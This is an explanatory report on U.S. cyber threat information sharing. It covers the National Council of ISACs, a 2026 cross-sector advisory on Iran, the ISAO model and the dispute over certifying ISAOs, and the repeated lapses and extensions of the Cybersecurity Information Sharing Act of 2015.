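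### How the centers organized themselves

Eleven ISACs created the council, at first called the ISAC Council, in 2003. GAO told Congress in April 2004 that they had done so without federal sponsorship. By then, participants included the centers for banks, power companies, water utilities, railroads and trucking.

In February 2004 the council issued eight white papers. One explained why DHS needed to clarify what it expected of ISACs, and another argued for including them in government exercises. The council also estimated that ISACs could reach about 65% of the country's private critical infrastructure. That figure is hard to interpret because each center measured its coverage differently. The public transit center, for example, covered less than 5% of transit agencies, but those agencies carried 60 to 70% of passengers.

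The council had 18 members in 2015 and 28 by August 2026, although the National Council of ISACs' *Member ISACs* described only 26 that November. Two of the 26 do not call themselves ISACs: the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, and Healthcare Ready, a nonprofit that tries to keep medical supplies moving during disasters.

Denise Anderson, president of the health industry's center, chairs the council. She already held the post in 2015, when she worked for FS-ISAC. According to the council's *About NCI*, the vice chair works for the carmakers' center and the secretary for the cable company Charter Communications. Members elect officers every year and re-elected all three in 2021. Since the officers have other jobs, the council probably has few staff of its own.

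*Cybersecurity, Information Sharing and Partnership* (Anderson, 2017), testimony to a House subcommittee, calls the council "a voluntary organization of ISACs." The council's public descriptions do not mention bylaws, dues or a budget. Outsiders can look up FS-ISAC's revenue and its chief executive's salary, but they cannot easily tell who pays for the council.

### Calls, exercises and lobbying

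The centers' operations staff hold a call about cyber threats every day and one about physical threats every week, and the council meets monthly. Between calls, members use an email list and send each other requests for information. The 28 members form 378 possible pairs, so shared calls spare the centers from having to maintain many separate relationships.

Suppose a water utility tells WaterISAC that someone has tampered with one of its pump controllers. Power companies may use the same model. A WaterISAC analyst can mention it on the next morning's call, and E-ISAC can ask its members to check their equipment. But if the utility labeled its report AMBER, then under rules like FS-ISAC's the analyst would need permission before telling another center.

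The council also holds emergency calls, runs its own exercises and takes part in national ones. At its Operational Coordination Forums, which HSToday described in 2018, ISACs and federal agencies looked for ways to work together better. The council helps new centers start. In a written statement to the House of Representatives in March 2015, Anderson said the council had mentored the aviation, retail and automotive centers and helped the oil and gas center re-form. Members share guides and toolkits that other centers can copy for free.

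Federal agencies can use the council as a "gateway" to the ISACs, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Elections Infrastructure ISAC is now a member of the National Council*. Reaching the government has been less simple for the ISACs. DHS told GAO in 2004 that it did not plan to give them a single point of contact. In 2015, Anderson complained that after four years of effort DHS still had not found places for all the ISACs at its cyber operations center. By 2017, several ISACs had staff there with top secret clearances who attended daily briefings.

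Anderson asked Congress in 2015 to recognize the council as the ISACs' coordinating body. In 2017 she asked for tax breaks for companies that join ISACs, and for legal protection for the information members share with them. The carmakers' center had received a subpoena for all its communications with one of its members, in a lawsuit to which the center was not a party. With help from other ISACs, it persuaded a federal judge in Illinois to throw the subpoena out. Anderson argued that companies would stop sharing information if lawyers could search a center's files whenever they sued one of its members.

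### A joint warning about Iran

On March 2, 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Iran War Puts Companies, Infrastructure on Cyber Threat Alert* quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group. He expected Iran to launch disruptive cyberattacks against the United States, Israel and the Gulf states, focusing on critical infrastructure and other easy targets.

Ten ISACs then wrote a joint advisory, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The Role of Cybersecurity Information Sharing Amid Geopolitical Tensions*. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, led the work, and WaterISAC contributed. WaterISAC told members in its *Cross-Sector ISAC Joint Advisory* (2026), posted on March 11, that the document described hostile groups, their recent activity and steps organizations could take. The advisory also covered physical attacks. Aviation ISAC's *Joint Advisory*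 mentioned that extremists inside the United States might attack public spaces or infrastructure.

The centers labeled the advisory CLEAR, so even a small utility that belonged to no ISAC could read it. They also stated that a center's participation did not mean its members were seeing more attacks. Without that disclaimer, a center might have hesitated to sign, since signing could have suggested that its industry was in trouble.

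Ten centers was a broad group by recent standards. When Israel and Iran exchanged airstrikes in June 2025, Axios' *U.S. companies brace for Israel-Iran cyber spillover* (2025) reported a joint statement from two centers, IT-ISAC and the food and agriculture center that grew out of it. The larger group may reflect the seriousness of the later conflict more than any improvement in coordination.

The warning was right. On April 7, federal agencies announced that Iran-affiliated attackers were exploiting internet-connected industrial equipment (The Washington Times, 2026). Organizations in several sectors had suffered disruptions, and some had lost money. But Hultquist had predicted much the same thing nine days before WaterISAC posted the advisory, and nobody has published a count of the organizations that acted on the advisory. Exposed controllers were still a leading weakness when attackers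 hit water utilities that summer. The advisory probably helped most by giving companies in many industries the same advice from a source they already trusted.

More than half of the council's members did not take part, and the council could not make them. It also cannot order a center to pass on a report, audit a center's work, set its dues or close it. Each center answers to its own board or parent organization. The council does not seem to monitor its members closely. In November 2026 its list still described the elections center as fully active, long after CIS had announced that it no longer supported the center, and gave WaterISAC's founding year as 2022 instead of 2002. Members could presumably vote to expel a center, but the center could keep operating without them.

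### Who decides what counts as an ISAC

The government does not license ISACs, so a group can call itself one without permission. NGO-ISAC, which has a network of more than 1,000 people who work for or with nonprofits, is not on the council's list. In May 2026 eight communications companies, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, announced a new Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026). The industry already had an ISAC, which it runs jointly with the government. The new center was not on the council's list in November either, although one of its founders, Charter, employs the council's secretary.

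Recognition usually comes from the industry itself. IT-ISAC says that sectors designated most of the ISACs through the federal National Infrastructure Protection Plan. The National Council welcomes organizations whose "sector leadership" has chosen them as the official forum for sharing threat information. They must also meet baseline criteria, which Anderson mentioned in 2015 but did not list. In December 2017, existing members voted unanimously to admit the defense industry's center.

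In practice, the council applies the idea of an official forum loosely. It has admitted two maritime centers, so a sector can evidently have more than one. In 2020 it also admitted the space industry's center, which is outside the 16 official sectors.

Joining the council is useful to a center but not essential. K12 SIX, a center for public and private schools below college level, operated for six years before it joined in July 2026. Membership let it take part in cross-sector sharing, exercises and joint responses to incidents, according to the National Council of ISACs (2026). Membership may also reassure a school district that has never heard of K12 SIX. But joining doesn't bring public money, and a center can attract many members without joining.

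Unclear recognition can still confuse companies. When the Food and Drug Administration encouraged makers of medical devices to join an ISAO, the broader legal category that includes ISACs, many thought somebody had to create a new organization, even though Anderson's health ISAC was already doing the job.

### Sector coordinating councils

The "sector leadership" that recognizes an ISAC is often its sector coordinating council. These industry policy groups grew out of the sector coordinators that lead agencies sought under the 1998 directive. Food and agriculture organizations agreed to form one in early 2004. It was to have 10 to 15 private organizations and negotiate with a second council of federal, state and local agencies. The industry councils also have a cross-sector body, the Partnership for Critical Infrastructure Security, so policy and operational warnings have separate national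 forums.

Within a sector, however, the same organization often serves as coordinator and runs the ISAC. In 2004 NERC did both for the electricity industry, and trade associations did both for railroads and water. The banks' ISAC, FS-ISAC, had no formal relationship with their coordinating council, though FS-ISAC officials told GAO that the two got along well. The defense industry's ISAC is now the "administrative and operational arm" of its coordinating council, according to the National Council of ISACs.

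Combining the jobs saves money and lets people who have seen real attacks inform the policy discussions. However, a company may be less candid about a breach if it suspects the details will appear, even anonymously, in an argument over regulation. The National Council also does both kinds of work, asking Congress for tax breaks and running the daily calls.

The overlap could give the federal government some influence over which centers count as ISACs, because CISA must now approve the coordinating councils under ANCHOR-CI and those councils may continue to designate ISACs.

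### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Some of the largest infrastructure companies think the existing bodies leave too much out. In February 2026 nine of them launched a nonprofit called the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. The founders are the insurer AIG, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, JPMorganChase, Lumen Technologies, Mastercard, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. The Alliance replaced an older working group of executives from finance, energy and communications.

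Its executive director, Michele Guido of Southern Company, told Cybersecurity Dive that in the older group "we still weren't getting to the cross-sector component." She said each industry had its own plans, but no plan brought them together. A defense industry association had made a similar complaint in 2015, when it wrote to the U.S. House of Representatives about a "stovepiping effect" among the ISACs, meaning that information moved up and down within an industry but not across to others.

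The companies also worried about the federal government's retreat in 2025, including staff cuts at CISA and the loss of the framework for private meetings with officials.

Under its 18-month plan, the Alliance will study which services several sectors depend on, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables, and publish an overview of how each sector works. It also wants a protocol establishing who makes the main decisions for infrastructure companies in what its leaders call a "polycrisis," such as a major cyberattack on a region that has just suffered a natural disaster. The rest of the plan is to support government operations against hostile groups and to advise on laws and regulations.

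Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, warned that operators could become confused if the Alliance duplicated or bypassed the ISACs. The Alliance's chairman, Ben Flatgard of JPMorgan Chase, said it did not want to duplicate the ISACs and had already been talking to them. The National Council mostly passes on warnings and the Alliance mostly plans for crises, but the Alliance also intends to expand information sharing. AT&T and Lumen helped found both the Alliance and the new communications ISAC within three months.

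A more serious weakness is that the founders come from only three industries and include no water utility or hospital. The Alliance wants to choose members with the resources to contribute to its projects. It plans to consult small utilities, but consultation would not give them a vote on whose service comes back first.

### Who is responsible for the gaps

The council's lack of authority helps preserve trust. A bank reports an attack to FS-ISAC partly because it knows the center's rules and roughly who will read the report. If the council could order FS-ISAC to hand its reports to 27 other organizations, some of which work closely with government agencies, banks would probably report less.

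In 2015, Anderson went further, writing that any government attempt to oversee what the centers produce would "eliminate information sharing." But electric utilities still volunteer information to E-ISAC even though FERC reviews its budget. Oversight also doesn't require access to members' secrets. An auditor could count the warnings a center passed to other industries, and measure how quickly it passed them, without learning which company was attacked.

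The trouble with relying on volunteers is clearest in a large emergency. Suppose a storm cuts a city's power while hackers disable its phone network. The hospitals' generators need fuel, but the fuel company takes orders by phone. Even if every ISAC warned its members promptly, nobody would have decided whether to restore the phones or the hospitals' power first. The National Council could bring the centers together on an emergency call, where they might at least notice the problem.

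Giving the council power over the ISACs would not solve this, because the ISACs don't control the power lines or the fuel trucks. The Alliance's founders control some of them and can make promises to each other, but setting priorities for everyone else requires public authority. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that without federal oversight, industry alliances lack the government's intelligence and the antitrust immunity that used to support their work.

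A voluntary council seems adequate for everyday warnings, though it could do more to show where the gaps are. Its one real power is deciding whom to admit, so it could require each center, as a condition of membership, to report annually how many warnings it sent to other centers, received and passed on. The requirement would have to be light, because a center that refused would lose its place on the daily call, and the other industries would stop hearing from it.

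## The 2015 order that opened the model to any group

The National Council's members decide which centers to admit, but federal law sets a much looser test for an information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO). Congress defined the ISAO in 2002, years before the term came into wide use. In a 2015 order, President Obama used that definition to encourage groups that did not fit any of the 16 sectors. The order started an argument over whether anyone should check that the new groups were competent.

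### What counts as an ISAO

The definition dates from the Homeland Security Act, which became law on November 25, 2002. In the U.S. Code (2024), an ISAO is "any formal or informal entity or collaboration" that public or private organizations create or employ for these purposes:

- gathering and analyzing information to understand security problems and how systems depend on each other
- communicating that information to help prevent, detect, limit or recover from attacks and breakdowns
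- voluntarily passing it to members, to federal, state and local governments, or to others who can help

The definition sets no minimum size and does not require a group to incorporate or charge dues. Security managers from three hospitals who regularly email each other about attacks could plausibly count as an ISAO. ISACs count too, since another section of the U.S. Code refers to ISAOs "including information sharing and analysis centers."

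The original wording covered only information about critical infrastructure, so it did not fit a group of law firms or sports teams well. In December 2015 Congress expanded it to include information about cybersecurity risks and incidents.

### Executive Order 13691

Obama signed the order, *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015), at Stanford University on February 13, 2015. He told DHS to "strongly encourage" the formation of ISAOs, the phrase Clinton had used about the first center in 1998. An ISAO could form around a sector, a region, a particular threat or "any other affinity." It could have public or private members and could operate for profit.

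Obama's order directed DHS's cyber operations center to coordinate continuously with these groups and allowed it to sign voluntary agreements with them. DHS would decide whether the groups' staff were eligible for security clearances. The order provided no start-up money for the groups and gave regulators no new powers over infrastructure companies.

Clinton had hoped that industry's center would send reports to the FBI, but Obama's officials asked for less. At a March 18 meeting held to explain the order, Mike Darling, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, said that if it led companies to form a group that never wanted to talk to the government, he would still consider it "a win" (transcript in U.S. Department of Homeland Security, *Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations Public Meeting*, 2015).

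### Gaps in the sector model

Tanner Doucet of the Internet Security Alliance, a trade association, suggested grouping companies by size and scope rather than by sector, because some companies belong to too many sectors. He gave the example of General Electric, which he thought fit into about 11 sectors and which took part in many ISACs.

Other companies had no obvious center to join. A law firm may hold its clients' merger plans, and a heating contractor may have access to a customer's network, but neither belongs to a critical infrastructure sector. Tim Roxey of the electricity industry's center said he would welcome ISAOs for both, because an attack that works on a law firm may also work on a power company.

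Small companies often had a center they could join but lacked the money, time or technical staff to benefit from it. Doucet said they didn't want to sit through weekly calls and just wanted to know "what button to push to stop the attacks." A new kind of group would not necessarily help them, since a regional ISAO can also hold weekly calls.

Chris Folk of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, added, without giving examples, that attackers had noticed the division into 16 sectors and were adapting to it.

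DHS could have asked existing ISACs to fill some of these gaps. IT-ISAC director Scott Algeier told the meeting that his center had already taken in food and agriculture companies, which could start exchanging warnings within days because they did not have to build anything. He had proposed in 2012 and again in August 2014 that DHS work with him to bring in other neglected industries, but the department had never formally discussed the idea with him. His approach would have been cheaper than starting new groups but would have left newcomers dependent on a center that technology companies controlled.

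### Guidelines for new groups

Obama also told DHS to choose a nongovernmental body to write voluntary standards for ISAOs. In October 2015 the department picked a team led by the University of Texas at San Antonio, with the Logistics Management Institute, a consulting organization, and the retail industry's sharing center as partners. The team, called the ISAO Standards Organization, received $2 million a year, according to its *Our History*. The Treasury had made a one-time payment of the same amount to rebuild the banks' center, but the ISAO money paid for guidance rather than for running any ISAO.

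Volunteers wrote the guidelines in working groups and took public comments twice, first on what a document should cover and then on the draft. The ISAO Standards Organization's *Guidelines for Establishing an ISAO* (2016) lists the chair and vice chair of the National Council of ISACs as the leaders of the working group on services. Both knew the work well, but their role also gave established centers a lot of influence over advice for newcomers.

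That document is the main guide for a new group. It lists five foundational services: collecting information, analyzing it, sending it to members, helping members share with each other, and surveying members. It also describes extras, such as a secure discussion forum or arrangements for members to help one another after an attack. A new group is supposed to choose services based on what its members need, and it can skip some of the foundational ones and still call itself an ISAO.

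Later guides covered narrower subjects, such as dealing with intelligence agencies and the police. The university's cybersecurity center, CIAS, counts 13 guidelines, which more than 160 experts helped write.

The Standards Organization's history does not give an end date for the federal grant. The organization replaced its annual two-day international conference with webinars, possibly because it had less money or because of the pandemic. Its guidelines are still online.

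### The dispute over certification

At the March 2015 meeting, Algeier asked whether the government would recognize a group that shared information but ignored the voluntary standards. Mike Echols, who ran the program for DHS, first replied that nobody had decided. He then said that groups would certify themselves and DHS expected the groups it shared information with to meet the requirements. Algeier concluded that a group could ignore the standards only if it was willing to go without government information. Echols said this was "not necessarily true," since the government also publishes warnings on its websites, and asked Algeier not to derail the meeting.

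Algeier had found an ambiguity, because a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice if the government gives something valuable only to those who meet it.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Solicitation for a Discussion on an ISAO Certification Model* (2018), National Security Council officials told the Chamber in January 2015 that they had dropped certification from early drafts of the order because it was unhelpful and controversial. The Standards Organization raised certification again while writing its first guidelines. IT-ISAC (2018) recalled in a letter to the organization that a clear majority voted against it at a public meeting on September 1, 2016.

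Gregory White, the organization's director, revived the idea a year later. His team expected the number of ISAOs to grow from dozens to hundreds, and nobody controlled who could use the name. The ISAO Standards Organization's *Solicitation for a Discussion on an ISAO Certification Model* (2017) proposed two voluntary levels of certification. For the lower level, a group could certify itself by declaring on a form that it performed the five foundational services. For the higher level, an outside body would examine how the group performed them.

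White had a reasonable point about numbers. People at the National Council's 28 centers can get to know each other on daily calls, but 300 groups would form 44,850 pairs. A supporter who had helped start Indiana's center argued on the ISAO Standards Organization's blog that building trust face to face is slow and expensive, so relying on it favors established groups. He also pointed out that Obama's order called for baseline capabilities that ISAOs should "be able to demonstrate."

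Most of the organizations that commented opposed certification. FS-ISAC (2018) argued that groups have to earn trust, that certification would burden new groups with little money, and that it could turn into regulation. The Chamber called it "quasi-regulatory." IT-ISAC worried that a certified group might stop sharing with uncertified ones for fear of liability.

IT-ISAC's best argument was that the certificate would cover the five services but not whether an ISAO's warnings are accurate or whether it keeps secrets. A company wants to know both when deciding whether to trust an ISAO. An inspector might have to listen to members' confidential calls to judge accuracy, which would make members less candid.

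IT-ISAC wanted to rely on the market instead. Companies could ask for sample reports and talk to current members, and if a group misused information, others would stop sharing with it. This works fairly well for an established center, but a new group has few members to vouch for it. A company whose secret leaks may also never find out which recipient leaked it.

The fear of regulation was somewhat speculative, because the certificates were voluntary and Obama's order gave agencies no new authority. But a bank examiner or an insurer could start asking why a company belonged to an uncertified group. Echols's answers had given companies some reason to think DHS would ask too.

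The commenters' own interests also matter. FS-ISAC and IT-ISAC already had partners who trusted them, so a certificate would add paperwork and offer them little benefit. Support came from people closer to new groups. The Cyber Resilience Institute's *ISAO Certification Model* (2017), signed by a co-founder of a sports industry ISAO, broadly supported certification but called the five services insufficient to create trust. It also raised the question of whether ISAOs would end up selling threat information. This is a fair question because the order allows for-profit groups, and a business may not want to share information for free if it can sell it.

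The British Standards Institution, which certifies companies, disliked the proposal for a different reason. In *BSI Response to the ISAO Request for Comment* (DiMaria, 2017), it called the self-certification process "totally meaningless" because a group would not have to explain how it protected information. It preferred a public questionnaire in which each group would state which security practices it followed and cite evidence. The institution was about to launch its own certification service, but its criticism of the form was correct.

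On January 25, 2018, the Standards Organization and its working group leaders agreed it was not the right time for certification. They decided to study how existing groups had built trust and to ask whether ISAOs wanted a council like the one the ISACs have (the ISAO Standards Organization's *ISAO SO Provides Certification Trust Model Update*).

Dropping this version of certification was sensible, but the next steps did not include a better idea from its opponents. FS-ISAC had recommended a scorecard on which each group would regularly report its sharing practices. From the scorecard and the questionnaire, a prospective member could have learned how quickly a group sent out warnings and who could read them, and no one would have had to decide which groups passed. FS-ISAC's recommendation also suggests that some established centers would have accepted modest public reporting.

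### Who formed groups, and who kept them going

Folk told the 2015 meeting that starting a group is easier than sustaining it. He had been watching organizers in Cleveland, where companies were willing to spend $50,000 from their marketing budgets in the first year because the idea was new. It was harder to find members who would still show up in later years.

The Advanced Cyber Security Center, a New England group, was already operating before Obama signed his order. By March 2015 its members had been sharing threat information for about four years. They included defense contractors, banks, drug companies, hospitals, law firms and universities. Every other Tuesday their analysts met at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston or a MITRE office in Bedford, Massachusetts, to discuss current threats and compare defenses. Between meetings they exchanged indicators online.

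For the first couple of years, the New England center's members did not want to share information with the federal government, but organizers in Chicago insisted on including the FBI. The New England members changed their minds gradually. When federal agencies took part in the center's first cyber exercise, several were surprised that companies wanted nothing to do with them, and some agencies began working with the center afterward. By 2015 the National Guard had joined the center's Tuesday meetings.

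The center's director, Charlie Benway, reported that 87% of members said they received useful intelligence they did not get elsewhere. Three quarters said taking part had led them to change or improve their defenses. These answers came from companies that had chosen to stay, but it was useful to ask whether members got the same intelligence elsewhere, because a group that only repeats other groups' warnings adds little.

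The Internet Security Alliance, by contrast, started as an ISAC in 2000, but Doucet told the meeting that information sharing was no longer one of its main functions. He did not explain why. The alliance survived as a trade association that dealt only with cybersecurity.

The law firms' group, the Legal Services ISAO, was closer to what Obama intended. FS-ISAC reported that the group gained more than 100 members in its first 12 months and shared information with other industries.

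Cases like the alliance's make it hard to count active groups. In December 2017 the ISAO Standards Organization's *Request For Comment* put the number of ISAOs in the "dozens." Six weeks later FS-ISAC wrote that "just a handful" had started since Obama's initiative. Both could be right if the larger figure included ISACs and other older groups. The current minimum is about 30, counting the National Council's 28 members in August 2026 and a few groups outside it, such as NGO-ISAC. The actual number is probably higher, because informal groups count and no group has to register.

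The hundreds of groups that White expected had not appeared by early 2018, which weakened his case for certification. The shortfall also suggests that official encouragement and free guidelines were not enough. Organizers like those in Cleveland needed members who would keep paying, and the order did little to help find them.

### Does a bigger group mean less trust?

One objection to opening the model is that companies share secrets most readily in small groups of people they know. Suppose each recipient of a sensitive report has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is about 9% in a group of 10, where the report goes to nine others, and about 63% in a group of 100.

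But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who can help. If each other member has a 5% chance of having seen the same attack, the chance that at least one has is 37% in the small group and over 99% in the large one.

The research does not settle which effect matters more. *Trust and information sharing* (Kollars and Sellers, 2016) links the rapid spread of ISACs to a "community-oriented logic consisting of cooperation and transparency," which it contrasts with traditional ideas about security. This fits the view that groups can build trust by working together, but it does not show how large a group can get before members hold back. *Trust and Collaboration to Enhance Cybersecurity*, an MIT paper, reports that current members of sharing organizations considered broad membership the most important characteristic and low cost the least important. This is some evidence against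 the objection, though companies that disliked broad groups may never have joined one. The title of a study from Delft University of Technology, *When More, Smaller Ones Are Better Than Fewer, Larger Ones* (Spijkervet), favors smaller groups, but the study's approach is theoretical.

Obama's order widened the range of groups that could form, but each group still chooses its members, and the order doesn't force anyone to share with strangers. If it leads to many small groups, members may trust each other more than in a few big ones. The risk would then shift to exchanges between groups, where a bank's report might reach people the bank has never heard of.

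Centers can also treat different kinds of information differently. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, observe that "information sharing" refers to many activities. A center can send a hostile internet address to a thousand members, but it may be better to share a description of how the attacker got in with only ten. At the electricity center, Roxey would not let equipment vendors into the part of the portal reserved for power companies, but he was willing to pass on indicators to other sectors.

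This works only if senders separate the two. At the 2015 meeting, an audience member complained that most ISAC traffic carried at least an AMBER label, so recipients could not pass it on widely. Omar Cruz of DHS's cyber operations center replied that his staff could ask the source for permission to share more broadly, and that sources hardly ever refused. Asking takes time, but a company could avoid the delay by sending two reports from the start, an AMBER one with the full story and a GREEN one with only the indicators.

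## The law that protects sharing and its repeated expiry

A company that wants to tell an ISAC about an attack often has to ask its lawyers first. Since December 2015, the lawyers have usually been able to rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies that share certain technical information about threats. The 2015 Act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has renewed it three times since then, for less than eight months each time, and has let it lapse twice. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026.

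### What the lawyers feared

To find an intruder, a bank has to inspect the traffic on its network, which includes messages from employees and customers. Wiretap and privacy laws restrict who may intercept and share such messages. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, Congress wrote the 2015 Act partly because companies worried that ordinary security work could get them sued under those laws.

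Competitors who exchange information also risk antitrust claims, though fear of such claims was probably exaggerated. The Department of Justice (DOJ) reviewed a proposed sharing program in 2000 and found little to object to. In May 2014, it and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs could still sue despite this policy statement.

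Sharing with the government brought two more risks. A report to a federal agency becomes a government record, and a journalist or competitor can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The report might also reach a regulator, who could use it to penalize the company that sent it.

These risks probably made companies slower to share and more selective about what they sent, but did not prevent all sharing, since FS-ISAC had thousands of members before the 2015 Act.

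### The 2002 remedy

Congress dealt with part of the problem in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which also defined ISAOs. Under the act, a company can send DHS information about its infrastructure that is not normally public, along with a written statement asking for protection. If the information qualifies, it becomes "protected critical infrastructure information." It is then exempt from public records laws, and a federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An ISAO can submit information on its members' behalf, which is probably one reason the law had to define the term.

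Suppose a water utility has a study showing that one pumping station supplies half the city. If the utility sends the study to DHS, the 2002 law keeps the local newspaper from getting DHS's copy. But the law does not protect the study if the utility sends it only to WaterISAC or to the power company that serves the station. The law also has no antitrust exemption, and it does not shield the utility from a lawsuit over how it monitored its network. A regulator that obtains the study independently can still use it.

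However, the 2002 law has two advantages over the 2015 Act. It covers physical weaknesses as well as digital ones, and it has no expiry date.

### What companies may share under the 2015 Act

The 2015 Act lets companies share two kinds of information with each other, with an ISAC or with the government. The first is indicators, which the Act defines broadly to include a method of breaking in, a flaw in software and a description of the data an attacker stole. The second is defensive measures, such as a firewall rule that blocks a hostile address.

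DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) details several conditions that apply. The company must be sharing to protect computer systems or the information on them, and it must guard the indicators it holds against unauthorized access. It must also respect lawful restrictions that the source placed on the information, so a company that ignores a binding AMBER label probably loses the Act's protection for what it passes on.

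Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. If the threat is a fraudulent email, the company can usually share the sender's address but should remove the recipient's name. An exception is when attackers take over an employee's account at a large corporation and use it to send malicious email. Other companies may then need the employee's exact address, because blocking all the corporation's email would be impractical.

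A company that meets the conditions gets these protections:

| Protection | What it does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the sharing | Covers only private entities; sharing with the government normally has to go through DHS |
| Antitrust | Competitors can exchange threat information and help each other with attacks | Covers only private entities; does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts |
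| Public records | Federal, state and local disclosure laws do not apply | Covers only information shared with a government |
| Regulatory use | Agencies cannot use the information in an enforcement action against the company | Agencies can use it to help write cybersecurity rules |
| Privilege | The company keeps its trade secret protection and attorney-client privilege | Covers only sharing with the federal government |

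As at NERC, a regulator who finds the same lapse during its own inspection can still act on it.

WilmerHale's *CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) pointed out that the liability shield covers monitoring a network but not operating defensive measures. A company can therefore block an address, as the Act permits, and still be sued if the block harms someone. The Act does not let victims break into an attacker's computers.

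Joining a center creates no duty under the Act to share information or to act on warnings. If receiving a warning created a duty to act, a small utility without the staff to read alerts might reasonably decide it was safer not to receive them.

### Which of the bank's reports the Act protects

Suppose the Ohio bank whose clerk opened the fake invoice sends FS-ISAC the hostile server's address and the file's fingerprint, after removing the clerk's name. The bank has met the conditions, so a court would have to dismiss a lawsuit over the report. The bank keeps this protection whether or not FS-ISAC passes the indicators on to DHS. If FS-ISAC passes them on improperly, only FS-ISAC loses its protection.

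Suppose the bank sends FS-ISAC a copy of the clerk's entire hard drive, including hundreds of loan applications. DHS and DOJ use almost the same example and conclude that sharing a whole drive may fall outside the Act, because the drive is unlikely to contain only indicators and defensive measures. The 2015 Act has no penalty for sharing too much, so the bank has not necessarily broken any law. But if its customers sue, the bank will have to defend itself under ordinary privacy law. It could have avoided this by extracting the indicators first.

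The protections also depend on the route. If the bank sends the two indicators straight to the FBI, it gets most of the protections but generally not the liability shield. It can keep the shield by first sending the indicators to DHS, through CISA's automated feed, web form or email, and then discussing them with the FBI. It can also report a threat directly to its own federal regulator. Even without the shield, reporting a crime to the police seldom exposes a company to lawsuits.

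### Gaps that affect the centers

ISACs and ISAOs generally count as private entities, so they get the liability shield and the antitrust exemption when they share with members or other centers. Most state and local governments don't count as private entities, which is a problem for MS-ISAC because its members are mainly governments. The Act makes an exception for public utilities, such as a town's water department.

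Private litigants can also still subpoena a center's files. The public records exemption applies only to information shared with a government, and the privilege protection only to information shared with the federal government. Neither would clearly stop a subpoena like the one the carmakers' center fought off. This helps explain why Denise Anderson of the National Council was still asking Congress for more legal protection in 2017.

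### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the Act a ten-year limit because, as Lawfare explained, its authorities had raised significant concerns. The limit was supposed to prompt a review. Instead, the Act's survival became tied to government funding bills:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expired, the day before a government shutdown began |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress renewed it through January 30, 2026, in the bill that ended the shutdown |
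| January 31, 2026 | The second lapse began |
| February 3, 2026 | A funding law renewed the Act through September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extended it through December 11, 2026 |

The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second lasted three days. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), Congress had not passed another extension by November 23.

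It is less clear how the law treats information that companies shared during the gaps. CISA's guidance lists both periods as lapses, but in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the law firm Wiley described the February renewal as retroactive to September 30, 2025, which would cover both. Retroactive protection may help a company that is already in court, but protection granted in February cannot encourage a company to share information the previous October.

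Anything companies shared before the Act expired stays protected. The 2002 law also remained in force, so companies could still send DHS information under its narrower terms.

### Did companies stop sharing?

Many lawyers expected the lapse to discourage information sharing. Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025) warned that it could have a chilling effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that without the Act's explicit permissions, even the market for selling cybersecurity services to other companies might collapse.

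There is little sign that sharing has changed dramatically. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long-term renewal. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or those already sharing from doing more.

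Daniel's view is useful, but his members had already decided to share and presumably had agreements in place, so they were among the companies least likely to stop. He also gave a general impression rather than comparing the number of reports before and during a lapse. An ISAC could make that comparison from its own records, but none appears to have published one.

Even those numbers would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided with the shutdown. If companies sent CISA fewer reports that October, they may have been worried about lawsuits or may have assumed nobody was there to read them. Daniel also noticed that CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts to its staff and budget.

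The earlier example of a bank deciding whether to report shows why a lapse might matter to some companies and not others. With legal protections in place, reporting cost the bank 4 and brought it analysis worth 5. If the lapse adds 2 in lawyers' time and legal risk, reporting costs 6 and the bank loses 1. But a bank that valued the analysis at 10 would still report, and one with an automated connection to its center might not ask its lawyers at all.

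A few weeks without the Act are also a poor guide to what would happen if it expired permanently. Companies probably expected Congress to renew it, so they had little reason to cancel agreements or rebuild their systems. The modest effect so far weakens the claim that sharing depends on the Act, but a permanent lapse could do more damage.

### The case for ten more years

On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defense bill. The House had passed a version of the bill that would renew the Act through 2035, but the Senate's version did not include a renewal (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The groups argued that AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws faster, so defenders need enough legal certainty to share information quickly. The Trump administration's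 top cyber officials also want a straightforward extension.

The argument about certainty is reasonable even if the lapses did little visible harm. An industry setting up a new center has to write membership agreements and connect its members' systems, which is harder to justify if the legal protection may end in ten weeks. Renewal also requires no large new program.

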